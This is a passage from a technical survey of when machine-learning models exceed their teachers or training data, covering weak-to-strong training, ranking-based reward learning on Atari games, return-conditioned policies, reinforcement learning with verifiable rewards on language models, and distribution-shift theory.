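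Pretraining is also necessary for the effect in ordinary language models. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 471 copies of two openly documented models, saved at successive points in pretraining, on labels from a smaller model. The task was to judge which responses were more helpful or less harmful. The earliest copies failed to beat the teacher. Later copies improved and passed it, and then their scores levelled off and fluctuated. The best predictor of success, ahead of pretraining loss, was how accurately a simple linear classifier could pick out the right answer from the model's internal activity.

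Yao and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model in which learning means turning an arrow towards the correct direction. Pretraining sets the arrow's starting point, and the teacher's labels pull it roughly the right way. Leaving out a term that vanishes in very large models, the student's expected squared distance from the correct direction is at most

w × starting distance + (1 − w) × (7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²)

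The weight w begins at 1 and shrinks as training continues. The second bracket is a floor, where δ sets the size of each training step, G bounds the noise in a step, μ is the strength of the pull towards the truth and φ bounds the teacher's bias. Doubling φ quadruples the part of the floor that comes from the teacher. A student can therefore surpass a teacher whose error is above this floor, but training longer on the same labels isn't guaranteed to bring the student's error below it.

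In the same setting, a student that starts from random numbers learns almost nothing, even from correct labels. This result applies to target functions chosen to be hard to learn from scratch, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that other theoretical work finds gains over weak teachers without pretraining. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) gives an exact condition for these gains in one family of simple networks. In two of the cases it analyses, the student gains only if certain complex components of the correct answer are negligible compared with the teacher's error. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) instead defines the student's advantage as learning the taught task while keeping knowledge of other tasks, which the teacher never had.

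None of these experiments is a strong case of upward generalisation. In the language tests, the teacher's labels and the test questions came from the same datasets, so the student was tested in distribution. The student also usually scored lower than the same model trained on correct answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that, under a shift, plain training on weak labels often left the student worse than its teacher.

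### Inferring a goal from ranked attempts

A learner can also improve on its teachers by working out what they were trying to do. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) introduced T-REX, a method that learns from mediocre attempts ranked from worst to best.

T-REX first trains a network to give every moment of play a reward, so that better attempts earn higher totals. If two clips have predicted totals A and B, the network's estimate of the chance that the second is better is

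e^B / (e^A + e^B)

Training raises this number whenever the second clip comes from the higher-ranked attempt. An agent then learns the game by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the predicted reward in place of the real score. If the network has learned that better attempts destroy more bricks, for instance, it may give an even higher reward to an agent that destroys more than any demonstrator did.

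Brown and colleagues tried this on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations for each from partly trained agents. The table gives the real scores.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

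T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games, while a method that copied the demonstrations did worse than the average demonstration in all eight. T-REX does not need very accurate rankings of the demonstrations. Human workers ranked pairs of demonstrations correctly between 63% and 88% of the time, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five games.

The reward network faced unfamiliar conditions, because it had to rate play that was better than any in its training data. The agent did not, because it practised each game for 50 million frames before the test. In five games the network's predictions followed the real score well beyond the demonstrators' range. In Pong it gave higher rewards to long games without a clear result, and in Hero the agent scored nothing. The agent's huge score in Q*bert is poor evidence of extrapolation, because the predicted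 rewards there matched the real ones badly. The agent had found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration contained.

A later method, D-REX, needs no human rankings. It adds varying amounts of random noise to a mediocre agent's actions and assumes that more noise means worse play. A network that learns to rank the results can then recognise play that is better than the original agent's.

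### Asking for a better result than any on record

The AI researcher Eric Jang sees D-REX as an instance of a general principle. In the blog post *Just Ask for Generalization*, he argues that generalising to the behaviour one wants may be easier than optimising for it directly. Reinforcement learning has to try out behaviour many times to estimate how good it is, and it needs more trials as situations become more varied. Supervised learning handles large, varied datasets much more easily. So Jang proposes training one network to imitate all the available behaviour, good and bad, with each episode labelled by how it turned out. At test time, the user asks for a good outcome.

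The *Decision Transformer* learns which actions tend to precede each total reward, or return, so a user can request a high one. Jang also cites AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the video game StarCraft. Its developers found that imitating all players, with their skill level as an input, worked better than imitating only experts. The requested skill was present in AlphaStar's data, whereas upward generalisation would mean requesting a return higher than any in the data and getting it.

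Asking a policy for a higher return than any in its training data usually fails. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that a policy's actual return follows the requested one up to a point near the highest return in the data, then drops sharply if the user asks for more. The paper aims to prevent this drop, which would make the policy robust to excessive requests.

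Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, explain the limit mathematically. With unlimited data, and a requested return that falls by each reward as the agent earns it, they prove that

requested return − actual return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Here ε is the largest chance that an action doesn't have its usual effect, H is the number of steps, and α is the smallest share, across starting points, of recorded episodes that earned the requested return. If no episode earned that return, α is zero and the guarantee no longer applies.

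Chance can make the policy choose badly even when the requested return appears in the data. In one example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a safe action always yields slightly less than the maximum return, and a gamble occasionally yields the maximum but usually yields nothing. Suppose the safe action yields 0.9, while the gamble yields 1 with a probability of 10%. Every recorded return of 1 came from the gamble, so a policy asked for 1 always gambles, and gets 0.1 on average. Asking for 0.9 would solve the problem here, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues also construct a case in which no request produces the best behaviour.

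A return-conditioned policy needs good examples even when every action has a fixed effect. In one such construction, learning a policy better than the recorded behaviour requires on the order of 10^(H/2) episodes, where H is the number of steps in the task. For 20 steps, that is ten billion episodes. Jang's examples suggest that a return-conditioned policy can do better than plain imitation when the data contain some good episodes among many mediocre ones. To do better than the best episodes, it has to rely on the network extrapolating correctly, and the experiments give little reason to expect that.

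### Joining parts of different records

Some methods can exceed every recorded episode without extrapolating, by joining the good parts of different ones. Researchers call this *trajectory stitching*. Suppose the records contain three trips:

- home → station → café, with a return of 0
- home → park, with a return of 2
- office → station → museum, with a return of 10

The best trip from home goes to the station and then the museum, but nobody has made it. Methods based on *dynamic programming* find it by working backwards. They assign the station a value of 10 because it leads to the museum, and so assign 10 to going from home to the station. A return-conditioned policy learns from whole trips. The best recorded return from home is 2, by way of the park, so a request for 10 from home matches nothing in the data.

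Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return-conditioned policies can't stitch in general, even with unlimited data. In their tests on simulated mazes, where the recorded behaviour was highly random and stitching was essential, dynamic programming methods did far better. With only 25 human demonstrations of a simulated hand manipulating a pen, the return-conditioned methods sometimes did better, because one of the dynamic programming methods became unstable with so little data. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) also treats stitching as a property of dynamic programming that plain supervised learning lacks. It gives a supervised method some of this ability by estimating the chance of reaching a goal and choosing actions that maximise that estimate.

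A stitched route can be better than anything the recorded agents achieved from the same starting point, so it passes the teacher comparison. The route as a whole is also new, but every step in it is on record, and the method needs only the outcome of each step. If the route required a street that nobody had taken, the records would not show where it led, and the learner would again depend on the network's extrapolation.

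## Reinforcement learning on language models

The chess networks and T-REX learned from other players' games, but a language model can also learn from its own answers if a program can check them. Developers train models this way in mathematics, where a program can compare the final number with the known solution, and in programming, where it can run the code against tests. The method raises scores, but researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably.

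That dispute is about how the trained model compares with the *base model*, the same model before this training. Upward generalisation depends on a different comparison, between the problems a model was trained on and harder or unfamiliar ones. A model could learn to solve training problems that the base model could not solve and still fail on anything harder. Most studies test only whether the trained model can do more than the base model.

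### Learning from checked answers

Researchers call the method *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model answers the same problem several times, choosing its words with some randomness so that the answers differ. A program gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

In a common version, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the size of each adjustment depends on how an answer did compared with the others in its group:

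advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four answers earn rewards of (1, 0, 0, 1), the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer gets −1. Training raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones. If only one of the four is right, its advantage is about +1.73 and each wrong answer gets about −0.58, so a rare success has a stronger effect than a common one.

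### Problems the model never solves

When all four answers are wrong, every reward equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards on that problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) that the problems a model most needs to learn from are the most likely to produce such groups.

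This also matters when success is possible but rare. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers has a 1.6% chance of containing a right one. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) describes models that had to apply four operations in a row to a string of text. With reinforcement learning alone, their accuracy stayed below 3%. A warm-up on worked examples of combined operations raised it to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with half the token budget of the runs without a warm-up.

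The zero applies only to one problem at one moment. Training on easier problems can raise the success rate on a hard one, as it did for the chains of word problems in *H1*, and the hard problem then starts to produce a signal. So reinforcement learning could still take a model past its base model, but the argument shows that it would have to do so by training on problems the model sometimes solves.

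### Giving the base model more attempts

A model that fails on its first attempt may succeed on its fiftieth. Researchers measure this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. If a model solves a problem with probability q on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^k

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises this to 60% for one and lowers it to zero for the other. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 30%, but pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%. The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants a single answer, but it can solve only one of the two problems.

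Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but their base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

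With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach a right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems that the models could solve. The base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 primary-school problems. It also gave a high probability to the trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two problems. Training a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, by contrast, raised its score at every number of attempts they tested.

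*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the problems a model can no longer solve after training are ones the base model solved only rarely. In the paper's simplified model of training, this can happen because the network settles on a wrong approach before any group of sampled answers includes a right one.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) identified 29 primary-school problems that a small model got wrong before training, when it always chose the most likely next token, and got right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. It could already solve them fairly often, on 23.5% of individual attempts. Training therefore didn't need to add a new ability to solve these problems, but the result doesn't show what happens on problems that a base model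 solves once in 10,000 attempts.

Some of the gain in their experiments came from better formatting. Du and colleagues gave another small model's answers a strict score, which required the requested format, and a lenient score, which ignored it. Strengthening a few internal signals, mostly related to layout, raised the base model's strict score from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. The lenient score changed much less. But a further 2,000 training steps raised the lenient score from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training also produced more correct answers.

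### A few decisions the base model would not make

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, traced the improvement to particular tokens. Training Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO raised its score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote each token as usual unless the two models' top choices differed, in which case the hybrid used the trained model's choice. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the hybrid scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

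Part of this came from the trained model's habit of beginning with "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin the same way raised its score to 13.2%. The trained model also often writes "Wait" before it checks its work, but inserting "Wait" into the base model's answers by a fixed rule cut the score to 4.5%. Timing seems to matter, as do many ordinary changes of wording, which made up three quarters of the replacements in a sample of successful answers.

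These results also count against a simple version of the selection view. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports that favouring answers to which the base model already assigns high probability nearly matches reinforcement learning on familiar kinds of task, without training. Zhang and colleagues found that this method recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH500, depending on the model, and gave no consistent improvement on AIME.

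A separate run with more attempts gave these scores on the AIME problems:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The trained model's lead disappears at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The hybrid's lead over the trained model is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead over the base model could be (95% interval: −0.3 to 10.7 points). Zhang and colleagues' result suggests that the trained model's own pass@256 understates the value of what it learned, though they don't conclude that training created solutions the base model could never produce.

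Reinforcement learning also blurs the line between selecting an old ability and building a new one. Suppose a solution depends on ten choices, and the base model makes each one correctly 40% of the time. It finds the whole solution about once in 9,500 attempts, so its pass@256 on that problem is under 3%. If training raises the accuracy of each choice to 90%, the model finds the whole solution 35% of the time. The base model already made each correct choice often, but it almost never made all ten in the same attempt.

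### Longer training and combined skills

The best-known result on the other side comes from ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a model for unusually long on several kinds of task. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) summarises its finding as a lasting rise in pass@k. In that paper's own 100-step experiment in mathematics, reinforcement learning seemed to raise pass@k a good deal at large k when the prompt switched off the model's usual reasoning format. But when the base model could reason in that format, with room for 16,000 tokens, its large-k scores came close to the trained model's. An awkward prompt can therefore make a base model look less able than it is, though this doesn't refute ProRL, whose training was far longer.

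Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model invented string operations one at a time, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to problems that applied one operation to the result of another. The model learned to handle pairs it had not practised and chains of more than two operations, which this training did not include. The skill carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Ordinary next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

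Practice at combining operations was essential. According to an introduction to the work by Yuan and colleagues, a model given reinforcement learning only on single operations became good at those but could not combine them. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), a blog post named after the paper, reports that the result depends on difficulty. On single operations, the base model catches up with the trained model as k grows, as Yue and colleagues also found. On chains of three or more operations, the trained model keeps a large lead.

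*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result. Its models solved linked problems in a small number system. They could do each part separately, but reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped only if earlier supervised training had included two-part examples. The zero-signal argument may explain some of the conflict, because Yuan and colleagues' training included two-part problems, while reinforcement learning in *Select and Improve* began with three-part ones. Yuan and colleagues also started from a large pretrained model, which may already have had some ability to combine functions.

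### A grammar with known ingredients

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, removed that uncertainty by training their own base model from scratch. Its data came from an invented grammar of 20 symbols. Each symbol can expand into one or more strings, and each of those strings can contract back into its symbol. If the rules are a → qs, q → nd and s → iq, a model can reduce the string ndiq to a in three steps:

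ndiq → qiq → qs → a

The base model was a small transformer trained on random chains of such steps, each applying a single rule. It then had to reduce strings to a target symbol during reinforcement learning. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it was in the right format and ended with the right symbol, even if the steps in between broke the grammar.

Answers were limited to 256 tokens, and the difficulty levels were based on this limit. At level 1, the shortest solution that applies one rule at a time just fits. At level 2 it is one step too long, at level 3 two steps, and so on. The model therefore needs shortcuts from level 2 upwards. Training used levels 1 to 3. The table shows how often the base model solved the 16 test problems at each level.

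| Level | Share of reinforcement learning problems | Base model, pass@64 | Base model, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 20% | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| 3 | 20% | 0% | 6.25% |
| 4 | None | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | None | 0% | 0% |

After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts. The base model had failed more than 16,000 times at each of these levels, which puts its average chance of success below about one in 5,000 per attempt. Levels 4 and 5 were harder than any of the problems used in the reinforcement learning, so this experiment, unlike most, shows a model exceeding both the ability of its base model and the difficulty of its training problems.

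Because the researchers knew every rule, they could check how the model did it. It had learned two kinds of valid shortcut. One merges steps that depend on each other, as in qiq → a, which replaces iq with s and then qs with a. The other performs independent steps at once, as in ndiq → qs. Early in training, the model mostly got better at single steps. Merged steps started to become more common after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single steps after about 12,500 rounds.

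Abdulsalam and colleagues compared this with a method that keeps only the successful answers and trains the model to imitate them. It improved faster at first, then stalled, and it produced many more invalid shortcuts. The difference lies in how the two methods treat failures. GRPO encourages a feature of an answer, such as a particular shortcut, when

share of right answers with the feature − share of wrong answers with the feature > 0

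Suppose four of a model's eight answers are right, and an invalid shortcut appears in two of the right answers and three of the wrong ones. GRPO discourages the shortcut because it is more common in the wrong answers (0.75) than in the right ones (0.5). Imitation trains the model only on the right answers, so the model learns the shortcut from the two that contain it.

The shortcuts appeared reliably only if the base model's training had contained runs of consecutive contractions. When the researchers kept the number of contractions the same but scattered them, the model learned far fewer shortcuts.

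The token limit qualifies the result, because a higher limit would have left room for solutions that apply one rule at a time, which the base model might have found. The trained model gained the ability to do the same work in fewer steps. This is still a real ability, similar to what experienced mathematicians do when they skip routine algebra.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, using the task of simplifying logical circuits. They invented names for the logical operations so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew, and used supervised examples to teach it to remove one operation at a time. After this supervised training, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted the token limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After further training with GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 at four increasing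 levels of difficulty, within 16 attempts. The researchers checked every step of these solutions and found them all valid.

The new shortcuts worked with variable names the model had not seen, and one extended to a new case. Training had required the model to simplify "X and (Y xor not Y)" to X, where the part in brackets is always true. The trained model also simplified "X or (Y xor Y)" to X on 7 of 9 circuits, although no example had shown this and no training problem had required it. In 11 opportunities, it never simplified "(X and Y) or X" to X, which has a different structure, so the shortcut apparently extended only to a closely related case.

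### Helping with the hardest problems

Cai and colleagues tried to overcome the zero-signal problem directly. Their method repeats three steps:

1. Let the model try each training problem up to 256 times, to find which ones it solves rarely or never.
2. Train it on a few worked solutions from a teacher, for 20 problems near the limit of what it can solve.
3. Use GRPO on a range of problems chosen to suit its current ability.

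Three rounds of the new method raised average pass@256 across five models and three sets of mathematics problems by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. In 538 cases, counting each model separately, a base model failed to solve a problem within 256 attempts. The new method solved 226 of these but failed in 38 cases that the base models had solved.

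The teacher's solutions make this weaker evidence about reinforcement learning itself, because Yue and colleagues had found that copying a stronger model can help a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. The starting scores also look low. Qwen3-8B solved 20.3% of MATH500 problems in one attempt, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 76.0% for Qwen3-8B-Base, so some of the improvement may have come from better formatting or from finishing answers within the limit. Ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes did just as well. On AIME 2025, it raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly above the curriculum's 33.3%.

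### Why the results differ

Whether training improves pass@k at large k depends largely on how often the base model already succeeds. If it solves a problem once in 50 attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is over 99%, and training can hardly improve on that. If it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, its pass@256 is about 0.3%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Yuan and colleagues argue that the pessimistic results hold only where the base model already does fairly well. This explains why a gain might not show up at large k, but not why trained models fail on some problems the base model could solve, which is a real drawback of the usual method.

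Longer training can also help, but it doesn't always. The shortcuts in the grammar experiment appeared late, and a run that stopped early would have shown only better use of single rules. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, however, pass@256 fell as training went on. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a model with a trillion parameters that scored 84.2% on AIME 2026 after a first stage of reinforcement learning and 92.5% after a second, with a round of training on its own best answers in between. These are pass@1 scores, so they can't show whether the model learned to solve more problems or only solved the same ones more reliably.

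The clearest gains over a base model come from tasks that combine skills the model already has and include some problems easy enough to earn a reward. The grammar, string-operation and circuit tasks are all of this kind. A problem in school or competition mathematics may instead need an idea that the model has not learned, in which case it may have no suitable skills to combine. Both sides of the dispute can be right, because they have largely studied different situations. Ordinary training on mathematics mostly makes existing solutions more reliable, while training on well-chosen combinations can produce solutions that the base model would almost never find.

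### Harder than the training problems

Several studies train on combinations of one size and test on larger ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on linked pairs of mathematics problems, similar to the chains in *R-HORIZON*. On chains of three, a model with four billion parameters scored 69.4% after training on pairs, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on the original single problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%.

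*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model could then solve puzzles with more numbers than it had seen in training, and also ones whose solutions combined the numbers in unfamiliar patterns. Some structures were harder for it than others of the same depth, and it remained weak on expressions whose complicated part lies on the right, such as a − (b − (c − d)).

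*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on separate skills does little for tasks that combine them, while training on the combined tasks also improves the separate skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both. On problems that needed a new strategy, their accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

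A model can also learn a good strategy but stop using it when problems get harder. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, gave a model the code of a function and one of its outputs, and asked for two inputs that would produce that output. After training, the model solved about 90% of such problems, including ones with functions it had not seen, usually by working backwards through the function. Accuracy stayed above 80% when the problems asked for three to six inputs, but fell to 6% on functions whose inputs and outputs differed in length. On the harder tests, the model often stopped working backwards and guessed repeatedly until it ran out of tokens.

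It helped to add training problems in which each output had only one possible input. These were not clearly harder than the original problems, and they were less like the harder tests, which always asked for several inputs. Yet the model trained on the mixture worked backwards almost twice as often on the harder tests and scored much higher on them, with similar accuracy on familiar problems. Pang and Wang argue that a problem with a single answer leaves less uncertainty at each step, so working backwards succeeds more reliably in training and earns more of the reward.

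## What theory says about gains and losses under shift

Theory can show which gains and losses are possible under stated assumptions, and sometimes why one is more likely than the other. The best-known bound on performance under distribution shift applies equally to gains and losses, so if losses are more common, it is probably because of how training selects a network and what that network computes outside its training data.

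### A bound that works in both directions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, analysed classifiers that give yes-or-no answers. Such a classifier learns from a source distribution S, such as the email of a spam filter's existing users, and then works on a target distribution T, such as a new user's email. For every classifier h in the set H from which the learner can choose, they proved that

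ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d/2 + λ

The terms are:

- ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the classifier's error rates on the source and the target.
- d measures how different the two sets of inputs are for classifiers in H. Any two of these classifiers disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs. The largest gap between those shares, over all pairs in H, is d/2.
- λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve. It is large when the two distributions need different rules, for instance because the new user wants newsletters that everyone else marks as spam.

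The proof has three steps. Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ, and let ε_T(h, h*) be the share of target inputs on which h and h* disagree.

1. If h is wrong about a target input, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*).
2. By the definition of d, ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + d/2.
3. If h and h* disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong. So ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

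Putting these together gives ε_S(h) + d/2 + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), and the last two terms add up to λ.

Nothing in the proof depends on which distribution the classifier trained on. Swapping S and T leaves d and λ unchanged, because d comes from an absolute difference and λ from a sum. Rearranged, the swapped bound is

ε_T(h) ≥ ε_S(h) − d/2 − λ

If the source error is 10%, d/2 is six points, and λ is two points, then the target error lies between 2% and 18%. The bound allows a gain or a loss of up to eight points, so it can't explain why losses are more common, except where a network has little room to improve. With a source error of 3%, for example, the range would be 0% to 11%, because an error rate can't be negative.

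The theorem applies to real networks that give yes-or-no answers, but the numbers it produces for them are usually useless. Estimating d from m unlabelled examples of each distribution adds another term to the bound:

4 × √((2V × ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

Here δ is the chance that the bound fails, and V is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. If V and m are both one million, this term is about 21.5. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the theorem then guarantees nothing about accuracy on the target. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2026) note in *Beyond Discrepancy* that theory based on the difference between source and target rarely guarantees high target accuracy.

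The bound also gets looser as networks grow, whereas practitioners often find that larger networks do better under shift. Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024) show how size can help in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They analyse a network with a random first layer, in which training adjusts only the second. If the network is large, it can fit the noise in its training data and still come close to the best possible error in distribution. Under a shift, however, the fitted noise causes an extra error that more training data do not remove. Widening the network or combining several separately trained networks reduces this error. In this analysis, size makes the loss under shift smaller but does not produce a gain. Real networks also train their first layers, so the result may not carry over to them exactly.

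### Why the training task has an advantage

The bound of Ben-David and colleagues covers every classifier in H, including ones that no sensible training would produce. In practice, training selects a network because it does well on the training task, and the best network for one task is seldom the best for another. A simple model shows how this favours losses. Treat the network's adjustable numbers as a point in space, and suppose that its score on a task Q is

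score on Q = c_Q − (distance from Q's optimum)²

where c_Q is the best possible score on Q. If training on a task P ends exactly at P's optimum, the network scores c_P there. On Q it scores c_Q − D², where D is the distance between the two optima. Its score rises only if

c_Q − c_P > D²

So the network can gain only on an easier task, one whose best possible score is higher by more than D². The table shows an example with c_P = 70 and D = 3.

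| Best possible score on Q | Score on Q after training on P | Change from training score | Shortfall against a network trained on Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 51 | −19 | 9 |
| 70 | 61 | −9 | 9 |
| 75 | 66 | −4 | 9 |
| 79 | 70 | 0 | 9 |
| 85 | 76 | +6 | 9 |

In an own-score comparison, the network gains if Q is easy enough. In a matched-training comparison it is always nine points behind.

The model also explains why networks withstand small shifts. The loss from a shift grows with the square of the distance D, so the network loses one point when the optimum moves by one unit and nine points when it moves by three. If new tasks are as likely to be easier as harder, with c_Q − c_P equally likely to take any value from −15 to 15, the network gains on 47% of tasks when D is 1, on 20% when D is 3, and on none when D is 4.

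Gains are easier if training does not reach the optimum for the training distribution P. Suppose that optimum is at 0 on a line, the optimum for the shifted distribution Q is at 3, and the score on each is 70 minus the squared distance from its optimum. A network that stops at 2 scores 66 on P and 69 on Q, a gain of three points even though Q is no easier than P. The network gains whenever it stops closer to Q's optimum than to P's.

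Noise in training could leave a network in such a place by luck, but with so many adjustable numbers, a random error is unlikely to point towards any particular optimum. In a network with 10,000 adjustable numbers, a random error of length 10 typically moves the network only about 0.1 towards or away from Q's optimum. Imperfect training leaves room for a gain, but something more systematic than chance usually has to move the network towards Q's optimum.

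Limited computation also matters for the matched-training comparison. Suppose that training on Q gets stuck at a distance of 5 from Q's optimum and so scores 45. The network trained on P is only 3 away from that optimum and scores 61, which is 16 points more. This may be what happens in the Indoor-Training Effect, and a model that never earns a reward on its hardest problems is an extreme case. Imitation allows gains for a different reason, since a majority vote can remove mistakes that the training objective rewarded the network for copying.

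This is an illustration, not a theorem about deep networks. Their scores are not quadratic functions, and a large network usually has many settings that fit its training data equally well. Some of those settings may also be optimal for Q, in which case D can be zero and the effect of a shift depends on which one training finds.

A simulation in *Optimal Data Distributions in Machine Learning* (González, 2015) gives some support to the idea that gains come from easier tests. A simple learner classified points on a line by fitting a weighted sum of powers and a sine wave. González paired 31 distributions of points with one another and tried 1,000 target rules for each pair, with 100 data sets per rule. In 25.8% of the pairs, the learner usually did better on a test distribution that differed from the training distribution. In these pairs, the test points were more concentrated and fell mainly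 where the learner had seen the most examples. González remarks that anyone free to choose the test would choose the region the system had learned best.

### What networks compute far from their data

If many settings fit the training data, performance elsewhere depends on how the network continues beyond those data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied networks built from *ReLU* units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They proved that the output of a two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line as the input moves away from the origin in any fixed direction, with the difference in slope shrinking in proportion to 1/distance. In their experiments, the outputs became almost perfectly straight (R² above 0.99) just outside the range of the training data.

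Suppose a network learns y = x² from values of x between −1 and 1, and beyond 1 it continues in a straight line with slope 2, the curve's slope at x = 1.

| x | True value | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.21 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 100 | 19 |

The error is tiny just outside the data and severe far from them, which fits the pattern of networks withstanding small shifts. The network can do better outside the data than inside only if the true rule matches the straight line more closely than it matched the fitted curve. For that, the rule itself must become nearly straight in the right direction.

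The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, infinitely small training steps and a squared loss. No real network meets these conditions, but Xu and colleagues saw the same straightening in finite networks of various widths and depths. A more serious limitation is that the proof leaves out components found in modern networks. Most language models use *layer normalisation*, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek and Whittle, 2025) proves that a single such layer keeps the output of an infinitely wide network within fixed bounds, however far the input is from the training data. Without one, many networks can produce enormous outputs for some inputs. The bounds prevent the largest errors, but the network then cannot follow any rule whose correct values keep growing.

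Xu and colleagues' theorem describes inputs that get ever larger. A photograph can also be unfamiliar because it is rotated or noisy, even if its pixel values stay in the usual range. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that in such cases the outputs tend to drift towards a constant close to the best blind guess, which is the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if it were used for every input. For a classifier trained on ten equally common classes, the best blind guess gives each class a probability of 10%.

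Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a small model to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the small model did this, the closer the main network's outputs came to the best guess possible without seeing the input. The pattern held on eight datasets of images and text, with several network designs and three kinds of loss. They also found exceptions, including adversarial examples.

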